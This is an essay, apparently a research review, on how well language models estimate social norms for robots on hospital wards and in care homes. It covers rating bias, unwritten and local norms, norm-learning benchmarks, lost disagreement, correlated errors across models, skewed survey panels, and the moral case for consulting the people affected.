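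The negative figures are odd because a model that couldn't detect discomfort would score around zero. Lockwood and colleagues think the models mistook engagement for comfort, but this would explain the negative figures only if the people who seemed most engaged were also the ones who found the conversation strangest. An item scored in the wrong direction would produce the same pattern. A live trial lends their account some support. People rated the strangeness of talking to a small humanoid robot at 3.5 out of 5 on average, while the model running the robot estimated 1.25. But the only participants were four members of the lab.

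### Inflated ratings and thresholds

GPT-4's scores also had a large error that its rank correlations don't show. When rating whether a robot should say what is happening or what it will do next, GPT-4 averaged 1.8 points higher than people on the five-point scale. It usually answered 4 or 5, and people gave ratings between 1 and 3 in many of the situations that it rated 4.

Whether this does harm depends on how the robot uses the ratings. Suppose a hospital robot makes an announcement only if the announcement's appropriateness is rated above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. An error of 1.8 points on a five-point scale equals 2.7 points on this scale, and the invented example below has an average error of 2.7 points.

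| Announcement | People's average | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "I am about to reverse" | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| "I am waiting for the elevator" | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| "I am turning left" | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| "I have collected a delivery" | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| "My battery is at 80%" | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The two columns put the announcements in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But the robot speaks only when it is about to reverse if it uses people's ratings, and makes four of the five announcements if it uses the model's, on a ward where staff may already struggle to tell the alarms apart.

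Subtracting 2.7 from every estimate doesn't solve the problem. The estimate for the reversing warning would drop to 4.2, so the robot would back up in silence. The estimates bunch near the top of the scale, so the error is small for the best announcement and large for the others. Raising the threshold to 6.8 would work, but the designer needs some human ratings to find that number. The designer also can't assume that models always rate too high, because the newer models that Eriksson and colleagues tested judged human conduct too strictly.

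GPT-4 inflated its ratings unevenly, and especially for plain statements of fact, which would bias a robot that picks the highest-rated option toward speaking over staying quiet. Equal inflation across all the options would not change the robot's choice. The correlation of 0.82 does not rule out the bias toward speaking, because Wachowiak and colleagues calculated it separately for each kind of response. It shows that GPT-4 could tell in which situations people want an explanation more, but a robot has to choose between an explanation, an apology and silence in a single situation.

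Even a good correction for a model's average error may not make its ratings of individual people reliable. The models that Lockwood and colleagues tested overrated comfort by an average of 0.92 points on a five-point scale, but about 95% of the individual errors fell between −2.38 and 4.23. Even after subtracting 0.92 from each rating, a rule such as "end the conversation if comfort falls below 3" would be close to useless.

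### A comparison nobody seems to have made

The obvious experiment would put two versions of a robot in the same place, one following norms from a model and the other norms from a survey, and see which people prefer to have around. A brief search found no such study.

The closest studies use pictures of robots. *Mind the Context* (2026) uses 2,000 scenes of the robot Pepper in homes and offices. People had rated nine actions for these scenes, such as vacuuming and carrying warm food. The paper compares a system that learns from those ratings with alternatives that include general vision-language models. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) uses similar home scenes. Its system accepts a language model's ratings when people would probably agree, and otherwise adjusts them using people's explanations, such as that a child is next to the robot. The explanations made the predicted ratings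 more accurate.

Better predictions may not make a noticeable difference on a ward, where the two robots might act differently twenty times a day or once a month. Before any trial, a designer could estimate this with little effort by running both sets of norms through the same planner and counting the situations in which the robot's actions differ. People on the ward would then need to judge only those cases.

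## Norms that are unwritten or local

Running two sets of norms through a planner shows where they disagree, but it can't show a norm that is missing from both. A common objection to using language models here is that they learn from text, so they may miss the many norms that people never write down. A hospital has a written policy on washing hands, but probably none against reading the cards on a patient's bedside table or hovering nearby while a doctor gives a family bad news.

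How serious the objection is depends on why the norm is missing. People follow and enforce tacit norms but seldom put them into words. *Where Norms and References Collide* gives the example of not using a stranger's toothbrush. Local norms hold only in one household, institution or community. For example, everybody on one hospital ward might leave the linen room door open because it jams. Other norms, including most about robots in corridors, are too new to have left much of a record. A model might infer a tacit norm from other things people have written, but neither a model nor a member of the public answering a survey on Prolific could infer the norm about the linen room door.

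### Why writers leave out the obvious

People write about murder far more than its frequency would suggest, and hardly ever mention that people breathe. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) traces it to philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, such as giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, someone who captions a photo of a cat and a dog has no reason to add that it contains no parrots.

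Researchers measured the effect in the captions used to teach models to connect pictures with words. In LAION, a collection of captions from the web, they estimate that about one caption in a thousand contains a real negation, and about one in a thousand contains a spatial relation such as "left of". Across 32 versions of one image model, larger models and larger collections were no better at telling before from after and only slightly better at negation, because the people who write the captions in a larger collection have the same habits.

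Negation matters for norms because a prohibition usually concerns something that isn't happening. People don't normally write, for example, that nurses are not using a patient's bed as a shelf. In the free-listing experiments, people similarly named fewer prohibitions than prescriptions.

Captions are an extreme case, however, because each is only a few words about one picture. Language models also learn from novels, complaints and advice columns, which describe breaches of norms at length. For example, hardly anyone writes down that you shouldn't sit next to the only other passenger on a bus, but people do write about strangers who did. This may be how models estimate ratings so well for hundreds of everyday scenarios, even though few appear in any rule book. If models could learn only norms written out as rules, Strimling and colleagues should have found much larger errors. Some of the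 image models that Kamath and colleagues tested also did well. OpenAI's o1, whose training data is not public, distinguished "before" from "after" 97% of the time, although it answered only 65% of the negation questions correctly.

### Reading in church and mumbling at the movies

A few of the models' worst errors on the everyday scenarios seem to come from gaps in unwritten knowledge. Three of the four models rated reading in church well below the American average. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took this to mean reading hymns and scripture with the congregation, while the models' answers fit reading a private book during the service. The survey didn't mention hymn books because anyone who has been to a service can fill in that detail.

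But plenty of text describes people reading scripture in church, and GPT-5 made the opposite error, estimating 1.6 points too high. The problem therefore more likely comes from the interpretation of a three-word phrase than from a fact missing from all text. A designer can fix it by describing the behavior more fully.

Mumbling at the movies is a better example of a tacit norm. People rated it 4.00 out of 9, while the four models' estimates ranged from 1.04 to 1.92. Mumbling is generally bad manners, but in a cinema it is a considerate way to ask who an actor is. Strimling and colleagues think the models apply the general disapproval and miss the exception. People learn the exception by going to the cinema and have little reason to write it down. A hospital robot could make the same mistake about whispering, which is rude at a dinner table but appropriate outside a sleeping patient's door.

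All four models were too lenient about kissing at the movies, by 1.5 to 3 points. This may reflect reporting bias, if films and novels dwell on the kiss and leave out the rest of the audience. Strimling and colleagues arrived at explanations like this after seeing the errors, and they call them speculative. A stronger test would use reporting bias to predict which scenarios a model will get wrong before looking at its answers.

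### Which mug to hand over

*Where Norms and References Collide* tests tacit norms that a robot needs for physical work. When someone says "hand me the mug" near one clean mug and two dirty ones, they want the clean one if they are serving coffee and a dirty one if they are washing up. The test set, SNIC, covers seven such norms, including not serving with decorative items and not clearing away things that somebody is using. It also includes two conflicts, such as the one between removing a hazard and cleaning a dirty item.

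The researchers wrote 120 scenes, and 210 people each read six of them and chose the object they thought the speaker meant. The researchers kept the 51 in which the object favored by the norm got or tied for the most votes. They then used a program to vary the objects and places, producing 9,000 test items. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 answered these with and without a list of the norms.

| Model | Correct without the list | Correct with the list |
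|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 44.1% | 70.5% |

The list contained every norm in the test, so a model still had to identify which one applied. *Where Norms and References Collide* concludes that the models lack strong knowledge of implicit norms but can follow norms they are given.

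The results support the claim about following norms better than the claim about missing knowledge, because people didn't score very well either. Across the 51 scenes, half of people's answers named only the object that the norm favored, and another third named it along with other objects. People could tick several objects, so their scores and the models' are not strictly comparable, but GPT-4.1's 60% without the list doesn't look much worse than a typical person's score. The list may also have helped by making clear that the question was about norms, which would have helped people too.

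The test also uses only text, so it leaves out the problem of seeing which mug is dirty. Nobody checked the 9,000 variations with people, and the models tested are now old.

### One family's New Year

A model can't work out a local norm from general knowledge, however good that knowledge is. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models can follow such a norm when they are given it. In this benchmark, a model controls a simulated household robot by choosing commands such as going to a person, picking something up or speaking, and simulated residents react. One of the six editions follows a family through the week of Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, in 100 scored episodes, and supplies the norms the robot should follow.

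Following a rule usually takes more than refusing to act. In one example from the benchmark, a household doesn't allow the robot to handle the glass carafe, and somebody asks it for water. The robot has to pour the water from a plastic jug. It fails if it uses the carafe or brings nothing.

On the Seollal edition, Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 each passed 87% of the episodes, GPT-6 Astra 85%, Claude Opus 5.5 82%, Gemini 4 Argon 78% and GPT-5.6 Sol 77%. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, passed 72%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, passed 37%.

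These scores alone don't show that the models were following the family's rules, because much has been written about Korean New Year and a model could have passed by using general knowledge. Kim and colleagues therefore reversed the norms in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for example, and ran seven models on both versions. The models passed 57 of the 77 original runs, and passed 56 of those 57 again under the reversed norms.

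So these models mostly follow a local norm once they have it, even when it contradicts the usual custom. Together with the SNIC results, this suggests that their main difficulty is finding out what the norm is. The best models still failed in about one in eight episodes. Some of those failures came from carrying out the right plan badly, which a better robot might fix.

Kim and colleagues caution that the edition covers one family's customs, and that changing its stated rules doesn't show how models would perform across households, communities or cultures. Their simulated residents may also react differently from real ones, and each episode accepts only one outcome, though a real family might be happy with several. Real families also rarely write down their rules.

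### Picking up a norm without being told

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes someone on their first day of work in a care home who has to learn when it is all right to change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. New workers don't get a full list of such rules and learn them mostly by watching people and noticing their disapproval. A care robot would have to do the same.

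One experiment simulates a simple version of this problem in a grid that represents a café or a shop. Six to ten characters, including a newcomer controlled by the model, run errands under a hidden norm. Whoever breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving only by a certain door, so that general knowledge is of little use. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new errands without breaking the norm.

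Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%. This is the most direct evidence that finding the norm is harder for these models than following it. People reached 88%, but that figure counts only the best attempt at each norm, so it shows that the task is possible but is weak evidence of how a typical person would do.

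How the models learned matters as much to a robot designer as how often they succeeded, because a robot that learned the same way in a care home would discover its norms by upsetting the residents. The models' guesses about the norm improved most after they violated it themselves, less after they saw others penalized, and hardly at all after they saw acceptable behavior. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that characters had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It then saw 173 unpenalized moves that broke this supposed rule, but revised its guess only after it was penalized itself.

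Real residents would also be harder to learn from. Li and colleagues point out that the penalties in their study are public and immediate, and that the norms never change. On a ward, people may just sigh and walk around the robot. Extra training raised a small model's success rate from 0% to only 13.7% at best, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

A robot that learns norms by watching people may also copy habits that aren't norms. In an experiment in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on exam questions and shared their reasoning with a newcomer only if its messages obeyed a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol. In some runs, members of the group also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most habits. One written description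 of the norm listed the right symbol along with three irrelevant habits. Limiting the length of messages made the habits harder to copy, but it didn't make the newcomers more selective. These norms concerned wording, and the newcomers ran on a small model with help from other models, so the results may not carry over to a robot on a hospital ward. A robot that did make the same mistake there would treat one nurse's habit as a rule for every shift.

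Models may miss local norms partly because they don't look for them unless prompted. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) had eight models write the next message in group chats whose members followed an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a bare "yes" or "no". On average, the models followed the norm in 33.2% of the 38 chats. When the prompt mentioned a possible repeated local pattern, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 from 47.4% to 81.6%. GPT-5.5 barely changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

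The starting figure is low partly because Winiarek and colleagues discarded chats in which a standard reply from a Gemini model already obeyed the norm. The chats were also invented, and there were few of them. Still, adding a sentence to a robot's prompt is worth testing because it takes almost no effort.

### Norms that are still forming

Wynn and colleagues argue that norms change too fast, and differ too much between communities, for a model's training to keep up. When a hospital gets its first delivery robot, there may be no norm to learn yet, because people on the ward have had little occasion to follow one or to demand that others do.

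In the week a robot arrives on a hospital ward, a survey would collect the staff's first impressions, and a language model would estimate them. Three months later, the staff may have settled on having the robot wait beside the sink, and text describing this norm might never leave the ward. The designer would have to return and ask the staff, whichever method supplied the original answers.

### What people leave off their lists

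Supporters of using models can reply that surveys miss tacit norms too, since people can't list what they don't notice. In *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks*, Brewer (2002) says people leave out things they do know because they forget them or don't understand that the list should be complete. Many people would probably also fail to list a norm so obvious that no one writes about it.

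This is a fair criticism of free listing, but researchers can ask in other ways. According to the methods chapter *Free list interviewing*, probing questions help draw out a fuller list from each person. Kamath and colleagues found that when people captioned 100 photos under ordinary instructions, two of the captions contained a negation. When the instructions asked for negations, among other things, 52 did. Requiring longer captions didn't have this effect. For a norm survey, this suggests asking "What would bother you if a robot did it here?" as well as "What should a robot do here?"

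People can also recognize a breach they would never have thought to list. A nurse who sees a video of a robot parked across the door of the staff toilet will know at once that something is wrong. A model given a description of the same scene would probably identify the problem too, because the norm is widely shared. The reply therefore has some force for tacit norms but very little for local ones, since the staff know about the linen room door and will mention it if asked the right question.

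### What each method can reveal

Besides free listing, a designer can observe a setting, let users correct the robot, or have a model generate norms. These methods miss different norms.

| Method | Norms it can reveal | Norms it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Free listing by people in the setting | Local norms they are aware of | Tacit norms, and bans on things nobody does |
| Observation | Tacit and local norms that show in behavior | Bans that nobody breaks, and the difference between a norm and a habit |
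| Correction by users | Any norm the robot breaks, including new ones | Norms whose breach people put up with in silence |
| Generation by a model | Widely shared norms, including many bans | Local norms nobody has described to it, and recent changes |

People can reveal any kind of norm by correcting the robot when it breaks one, but each breach is unpleasant for somebody. Some norms, such as not waking a patient who has just had surgery, should not be broken even once, so the designer has to find them before the robot arrives. A language model can help by going through the robot's possible actions one by one and looking for an objection to each. Few people would have the patience to do this for hundreds of actions, and it can uncover prohibitions that no one would list. The model will also raise some objections that nobody on the ward shares.

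Observation works best together with questions. Someone who spent a few nights on the ward would see that the linen room door is always open, but couldn't tell whether this was a rule, a habit or an accident. A nurse could explain in a sentence that the door jams, and the designer could add that sentence to the robot's instructions.

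## Lost disagreement and errors that models share

Even when a model has learned a norm, its answers can mislead a designer in two ways that people often confuse. A single model tends to give homogenized answers, which vary less than those of the people they stand for and so hide disagreement on a ward. Different models also make correlated errors, meaning that they err in the same direction on the same items, which limits what a designer can gain by querying a second or third model.

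### What the average hides

Suppose patients rate how appropriate it would be for a hospital robot to greet them by name as it passes, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 9 (very appropriate). On one ward everybody answers 5. On another, half the patients answer 1 and half answer 9. The average is 5 on both wards, but the standard deviation is 0 on the first and 4 on the second.

Suppose also that every patient rates passing in silence at 4. A robot that followed the averages would greet everyone on both wards. Nobody on the first ward would much mind, but half the patients on the second would find the greeting very inappropriate. If the robot learned each patient's preference on the second ward, it would greet the half who rate greeting at 9 and pass the others in silence, which they rate at 4. This would raise the average rating there from 5 to 6.5. Learning preferences would gain nothing on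 the first ward. The designer therefore needs to know the spread of ratings to decide whether the robot should have one rule or ask each patient.

The spread of ratings also determines how many people to survey. Individual Americans' ratings of everyday behavior had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so an average with a standard error of 0.3 requires (2/0.3)² ≈ 44 raters. A designer who estimated the spread at 1 point from simulated respondents would recruit 11, and the real standard error would be 0.6.

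### How narrow the answers are

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 Americans and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, how people would react to breaches of everyday norms. People's ratings of emotional strength were spread fairly evenly over the scale, while all six models gave more concentrated ratings, mostly near the middle. Some narrowing is to be expected, because each model stood in for hundreds of people without using personas.

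Narrow answers can also leave out what people care about. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-generated answers to an open question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model answer covered four themes and the typical human answer only one, but the model answers were more alike. A request to delete the data appeared in 29.6% of the human answers and 11.1% of the model answers. A designer who read only the model answers would underestimate the demand for deletion.

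Simulated respondents can also misrepresent who disagrees with whom. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The invented example below, which assumes equal numbers of nurses and visitors, shows why a designer could miss this.

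| Source of ratings | Nurses' average | Visitors' average | Standard deviation within each group | Overall standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.06 |
| Simulated respondents | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.06 |

The overall variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages. This is 4 + 0.25 for the real people and 0.25 + 4 for the simulated ones, so both totals are 4.25. But the simulated data suggest a robot that greets nurses and ignores visitors, even though group membership predicts very little about what the real people want.

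Models exaggerate some group differences and understate others, so a designer can't correct the differences by shrinking them all or stretching them all. When Eriksson and colleagues asked models to estimate national averages, the estimates varied across societies less than half as much as the survey averages did.

### Attempts to restore the spread

The simplest remedy is to ask a model the same question many times and treat the answers as a sample of people. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested this on 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had also rated. They asked four models 500 times per scenario and measured how far the resulting distributions were from the human ones. Repeated sampling was consistently among the weakest methods, and it was the weakest on 36 questions about family life from a survey covering 32 countries. Repeated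 answers differ because a model generates text with some randomness, and there is no reason for that randomness to match the disagreement among patients.

Dillion and her coauthors gave Meta's Llama 3.3 the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and urban or rural home of 16,000 survey participants and had it answer as each of them. The simulated answers correlated with the participants' own at 0.28, so they accounted for about 8% of the variance. The overall distributions of these persona answers were closer to the human distributions than those from repeated sampling, but not as close as those from the best of the other methods.

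More detailed personas may not solve the problem, because *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that they still fail to reproduce individuals. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated respondents varied more when the model had a person's own survey answers instead of only demographic facts. But a designer can build such respondents only for people who have already answered a survey.

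Asking a model to answer as a professional raises the same concern. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models answered cybersecurity surveys as specialists in the field. Repeated runs of one model agreed with each other more than with the specialists, and the answers again varied too little and clustered toward the middle. Designers of a robot that works with nurses may similarly find that telling a model it is a night nurse changes its tone more than its answers.

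Another possibility is to fine-tune a model on survey data, which means training it further on those data. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* suggests this because the text that models learn from comes from the small share of people who write in public. This is a proposal rather than a result, and it too requires human answers first.

Asking models about the population directly, instead of having them simulate its members, worked best in the study by Dillion and colleagues. For a robot, the question might be, "Out of 100 patients on this ward, how many would give each rating from 1 to 9?" The researchers also had models estimate the average and standard deviation, and turned these into a bell curve. By one of the three measures of distance, a blend of this curve and the shares the models gave for each rating came closest to the human distribution on the family questions in 21 of the 32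 countries for GPT-4.1 and in 26 for Llama 3.3.

A designer who suspects that a ward is split should ask for the share of people who would give each rating. A bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, cut off at the ends of the scale, still peaks at 5, a rating that nobody on the divided ward gave.

A designer can also ask a model directly how much people will disagree about a behavior, which gives a rough idea of which behaviors to survey. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real ones at 0.53 across the moral scenarios. However, a designer can't rely on a model's confidence to find its mistakes. GPT-5's confidence in its own answers had almost no relation to its errors (−0.02), and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident where its errors were larger.

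A broader test gave similar results. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) used 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 people agreed with. They treated the probability a model assigned to "yes" as the share of a simulated population that agrees. For the best of 35 models, the level of consensus on each statement correlated with the human level at 0.43, compared with a reliability of 0.60 for the human figures.

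Even perfect shares would not tell the robot which patients want a greeting. It would still have to ask them.

### Why several models are worth fewer than they seem

Consulting several models might catch one model's mistakes, unless the others share them. To check for shared mistakes, Strimling and colleagues subtracted the human average from each model's estimate for all 555 scenarios, then correlated the resulting errors for each pair of models.

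| Pair of models | Correlation of their errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.29 |

The six correlations average 0.49. The two OpenAI models were no more alike than most other pairs, so choosing models from different companies would not have avoided the problem.

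To see what this does to an average, suppose that k models each have errors with standard deviation s, and that the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors consists of k terms equal to s² and k(k − 1) terms equal to rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{k s^2 + k(k-1) r s^2}{k^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right]$$

If the models' errors are independent, their correlation r is 0, and averaging four models cuts the error to √(1/4), or 50% of one model's. At r = 0.5, averaging four cuts it only to √0.625, or about 79%. Adding models reduces only the part of the error they don't share, so even an unlimited number would leave about 71%. At this correlation, averaging four models reduces error as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones, and averaging a thousand is equivalent to averaging slightly fewer than two.

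A designer who already uses the best model gains even less from averaging. GPT-4.5 alone had a mean absolute error of 0.68 points. The average of the four models would have an error of roughly 0.61, based on their individual errors and the correlations in the table, and assuming normal errors centered on zero. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been about 0.39.

Chance variation in the survey causes part of the correlation between the models' errors. If chance raises the human average for one scenario by 0.3 points, all four models appear 0.3 points too low on it. Removing this shared noise, using the survey's typical standard error of 0.32, lowers the average correlation from 0.49 to about 0.43. Averaging four models would then cut the error to 76% of a single model's, which is hardly better than before the correction.

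The correlations are also unaffected by any error that is the same on every scenario. The newer models that Eriksson and colleagues tested all rated behaviors as less acceptable than people did, so the average of their ratings would also be too strict.

#### When the models agree

Comparing models can reveal only the errors they don't share. If two models' estimates are both 2 points too high, the difference between them is zero. In the simple case behind the formula, with normally distributed errors of equal variance, the average of four models is just as likely to be far off when they agree closely as when they disagree widely. In practice, models may disagree more on difficult scenarios, so agreement probably carries some information, but it is still weak evidence that the estimates are right.

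People rated drinking water at a job interview 5.39 out of 9 on average, while the four models' estimates ranged from 6.85 to 8.28. People rated writing at an interview 4.94 on average. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all overestimated this rating by at least 2.4 points and were within 0.7 points of each other, while Claude Sonnet 4 underestimated it by 3.7 points. A majority vote among the models would therefore have chosen the overestimate.

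Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one model is wrong. A designer who noticed that Claude's answer was far from the others would have had good reason to ask people about writing at interviews. Asking people can add information that a fifth model may lack, because people's errors have different causes. Comparing models would not reveal the scenarios on which they all make the same mistake.

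### Whose norms the answers resemble

Shared errors are more serious if they mainly affect particular groups. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports the 90-society survey that Eriksson and colleagues later used to test models. The survey covers 15 behaviors in 10 situations, such as laughing in a library or eating on a bus. People in all the societies ranked the combinations in a similar order, which helps explain how a model can predict any one country's ratings fairly well while missing how countries differ.

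Societies that put care and liberty ahead of values such as purity were more permissive overall, especially about behavior that people consider vulgar, but they were relatively strict about behavior that people consider inconsiderate. Sweden and Ethiopia were at opposite ends of this scale. A company moving a robot from one to the other could not just make it more cautious about everything, because norms on vulgar and inconsiderate behavior shift differently.

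*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies, and they stereotyped other societies, especially those in the Middle East.

The results for the family questions that Dillion and her coauthors used don't divide countries so clearly. GPT-4.1's estimates of national averages were closest for the United States, Italy and Hungary, but among the worst for Denmark and France, as well as Japan. Llama 3.3 estimated averages best for India and South Africa, but those two countries were among its worst when it answered as individual people. A model can get a country's average right without reproducing individual people's answers, although those answers are also harder to predict where people disagree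 more.

Differences within one country matter more to a single hospital. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 11 models estimate how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb, and compared the answers with those of 100 Americans. Every model came closest to people under 40 who had never married and had no children. Eight of the 11 were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, and the other three to the lowest income group. The groups were small and the models are older, so the details may not hold. If the age pattern does hold, the models' estimates are a poor fit for a hospital ward, where many patients are old.

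*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), by the Pew team, similarly reports that simulated surveys were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

#### Expecting people to punish more than they do

A robot also has to respond appropriately when somebody breaks a norm. Suppose a visitor is talking loudly on the phone beside a sleeping patient. The robot could say something, call a nurse or carry on with its delivery. Rai and her coauthors tested this kind of judgment with NormReact, a set of 450 breaches of everyday norms drawn mostly from online posts. People and models predicted what family and friends, acquaintances and strangers would do and judged what they should do.

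"Do nothing" made up 60% of the responses people expected from strangers, compared with 38% from acquaintances and 22% from family and close friends. All six models predicted too much punishment overall, especially gossip and verbal confrontation, and were least accurate for strangers. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models shifted from gossip toward confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

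GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated how wrong the breaches were about as people did, but still predicted too much punishment. A designer who checked only the appropriateness ratings would miss the problem. For most visitors, a delivery robot is closer to a stranger than to a friend, so a robot that followed the models' predictions would probably reprimand people too often.

The human benchmark has weaknesses too. Some scenarios had only three raters, and Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms. If so, the models' estimates are even further from what really happens. The raters were also all in the United States, and *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021) found that accepted responses vary between countries.

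### Survey panels are skewed as well

Supporters of using models can reply that people who answer online surveys aren't typical either. The participants in the 90-society survey had an average age of 27, and at least 55% were students. Only about 61% passed the attention checks. If a designer rejects a model because it resembles young Americans, surveying young people on Prolific instead gains little. Recruiting more people like them won't correct the skew, just as repeating a question won't correct a model's bias.

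Unlike a model, a survey can record who answered, so a designer can reweight the answers to fit a different group. Suppose people over 60 give a behavior an average of 4 and younger people give it 6. If 20% of the panel is over 60, the survey average is 5.6. If 70% of the patients on the ward are over 60, the reweighted average is 4.6. This works only if the older people on the panel resemble the older patients, and people over 60 who take online surveys may be unusual. But the designer can check by asking a few patients, or recruit more people from the missing group. A model will also estimate an average for people over 60, but the designer has no answers from older people to count or reweight.

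Fake respondents are a harder problem for cheap surveys. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five AI accounts on opt-in panels, where anyone can sign up, could in theory earn $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, which gives each person one account and fewer than two surveys a month, the same person would earn about $22. Atske (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but no single method reliably solves the problem.

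If models wrote some of the supposedly human answers, the survey will show less disagreement than exists among people, and a model tested against it will look more accurate than it is. A designer who hands the questions to patients and staff in person avoids most of this risk but pays more per answer.

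## Accountability to the people who live with the robot

Surveying patients and staff in person keeps fake respondents out of the data. There is also a moral reason to ask them, even if a model could predict every answer. Suppose a man correctly predicts that his wife would agree to sell their car, and sells it while she is at work. She still has a complaint, because the decision was partly hers and he made it without her. Similarly, if a model perfectly predicts what care home residents would say about a robot, the residents still haven't been asked.

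The argument runs as follows:

1. The people who have to live with a robot's rules should have a say in them.
2. A person has a say only if the designer takes account of something that person does, such as answering, objecting or refusing to answer.
3. A designer who relies on a model's prediction takes account of nothing those people do.
4. So a designer who relies on a prediction has not given them a say, however accurate it is.
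5. So a designer should not replace asking them with a prediction.

### How far the premises hold

The claim that people should have a say is most plausible for rules about their bedrooms, their bodies and their private information. People don't generally expect a hospital to consult patients about which side of the corridor a cart should use, and many of a robot's rules are like that. Consultation also takes time from people who may be ill or busy. Some may not want to be consulted, but finding that out would also require asking them.

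It is more disputed whether people have to take part themselves to have a say. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew, Bergman and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with generative AI, including the 2023 paper by Dillion and colleagues on moral judgments. Speed or scale was a stated reason in fourteen of the proposals, and cost in eight. Three of the proposals were commercial products. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) describes a company that advertises user research "without the users".

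Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome practical problems such as invented facts and outdated attitudes. Their main objection is that replacing people conflicts with the reasons for involving them, which include representation and inclusion. Representation means that a decision reflects people's interests and responds when those interests change. Inclusion means that people have some power over the decision. An accurate model provides no inclusion. It could provide a weak kind of representation, though none of the proposals explained how to correct a model that got people wrong. Someone who thinks designers owe people only representation will therefore reject the second premise, but the sale of the car suggests that representation is sometimes not enough.

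They also value understanding, meaning a researcher's ability to imagine trading places with a participant. If an alien pressed "2" on a seven-point scale, a researcher would have no good reason to record that as a preference. They consider language models less foreign than an alien, since the models learn from human text, but still doubt that a researcher can imagine trading places with one. This matters more for science than for accountability, although a nurse who hears a resident's answer can imagine lying in that resident's bed when the door opens.

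The third premise holds even for a perfect model, but such a model would make the second premise harder to defend. If a resident changed her mind, a perfect predictor would change its answer, and the robot's rule might change with it. She would have influence without doing anything, and some people might count that as a say. But she would still lack control. Agnew and colleagues list powers of human participants, including withholding data, opting out and expressing discontent. A resident can leave a questionnaire blank as a protest, but she can't stop a model from predicting what she would have written. The argument is therefore stronger when it rests on control.

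### Thirty-one residents to nine

In a hypothetical care home with 40 residents, a robot refills water jugs in the morning. Its designer has to decide whether it may enter a bedroom when the door is ajar and nobody answers its knock. A language model correctly predicts that 31 residents would allow this and nine would not. The home adopts the majority's rule, which also applies to Ruth, a blind resident who is one of the nine.

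A survey would have produced the same count and the same rule. Whether Ruth lost anything by not being asked depends on what asking her might have provided, and each possibility is best considered separately.

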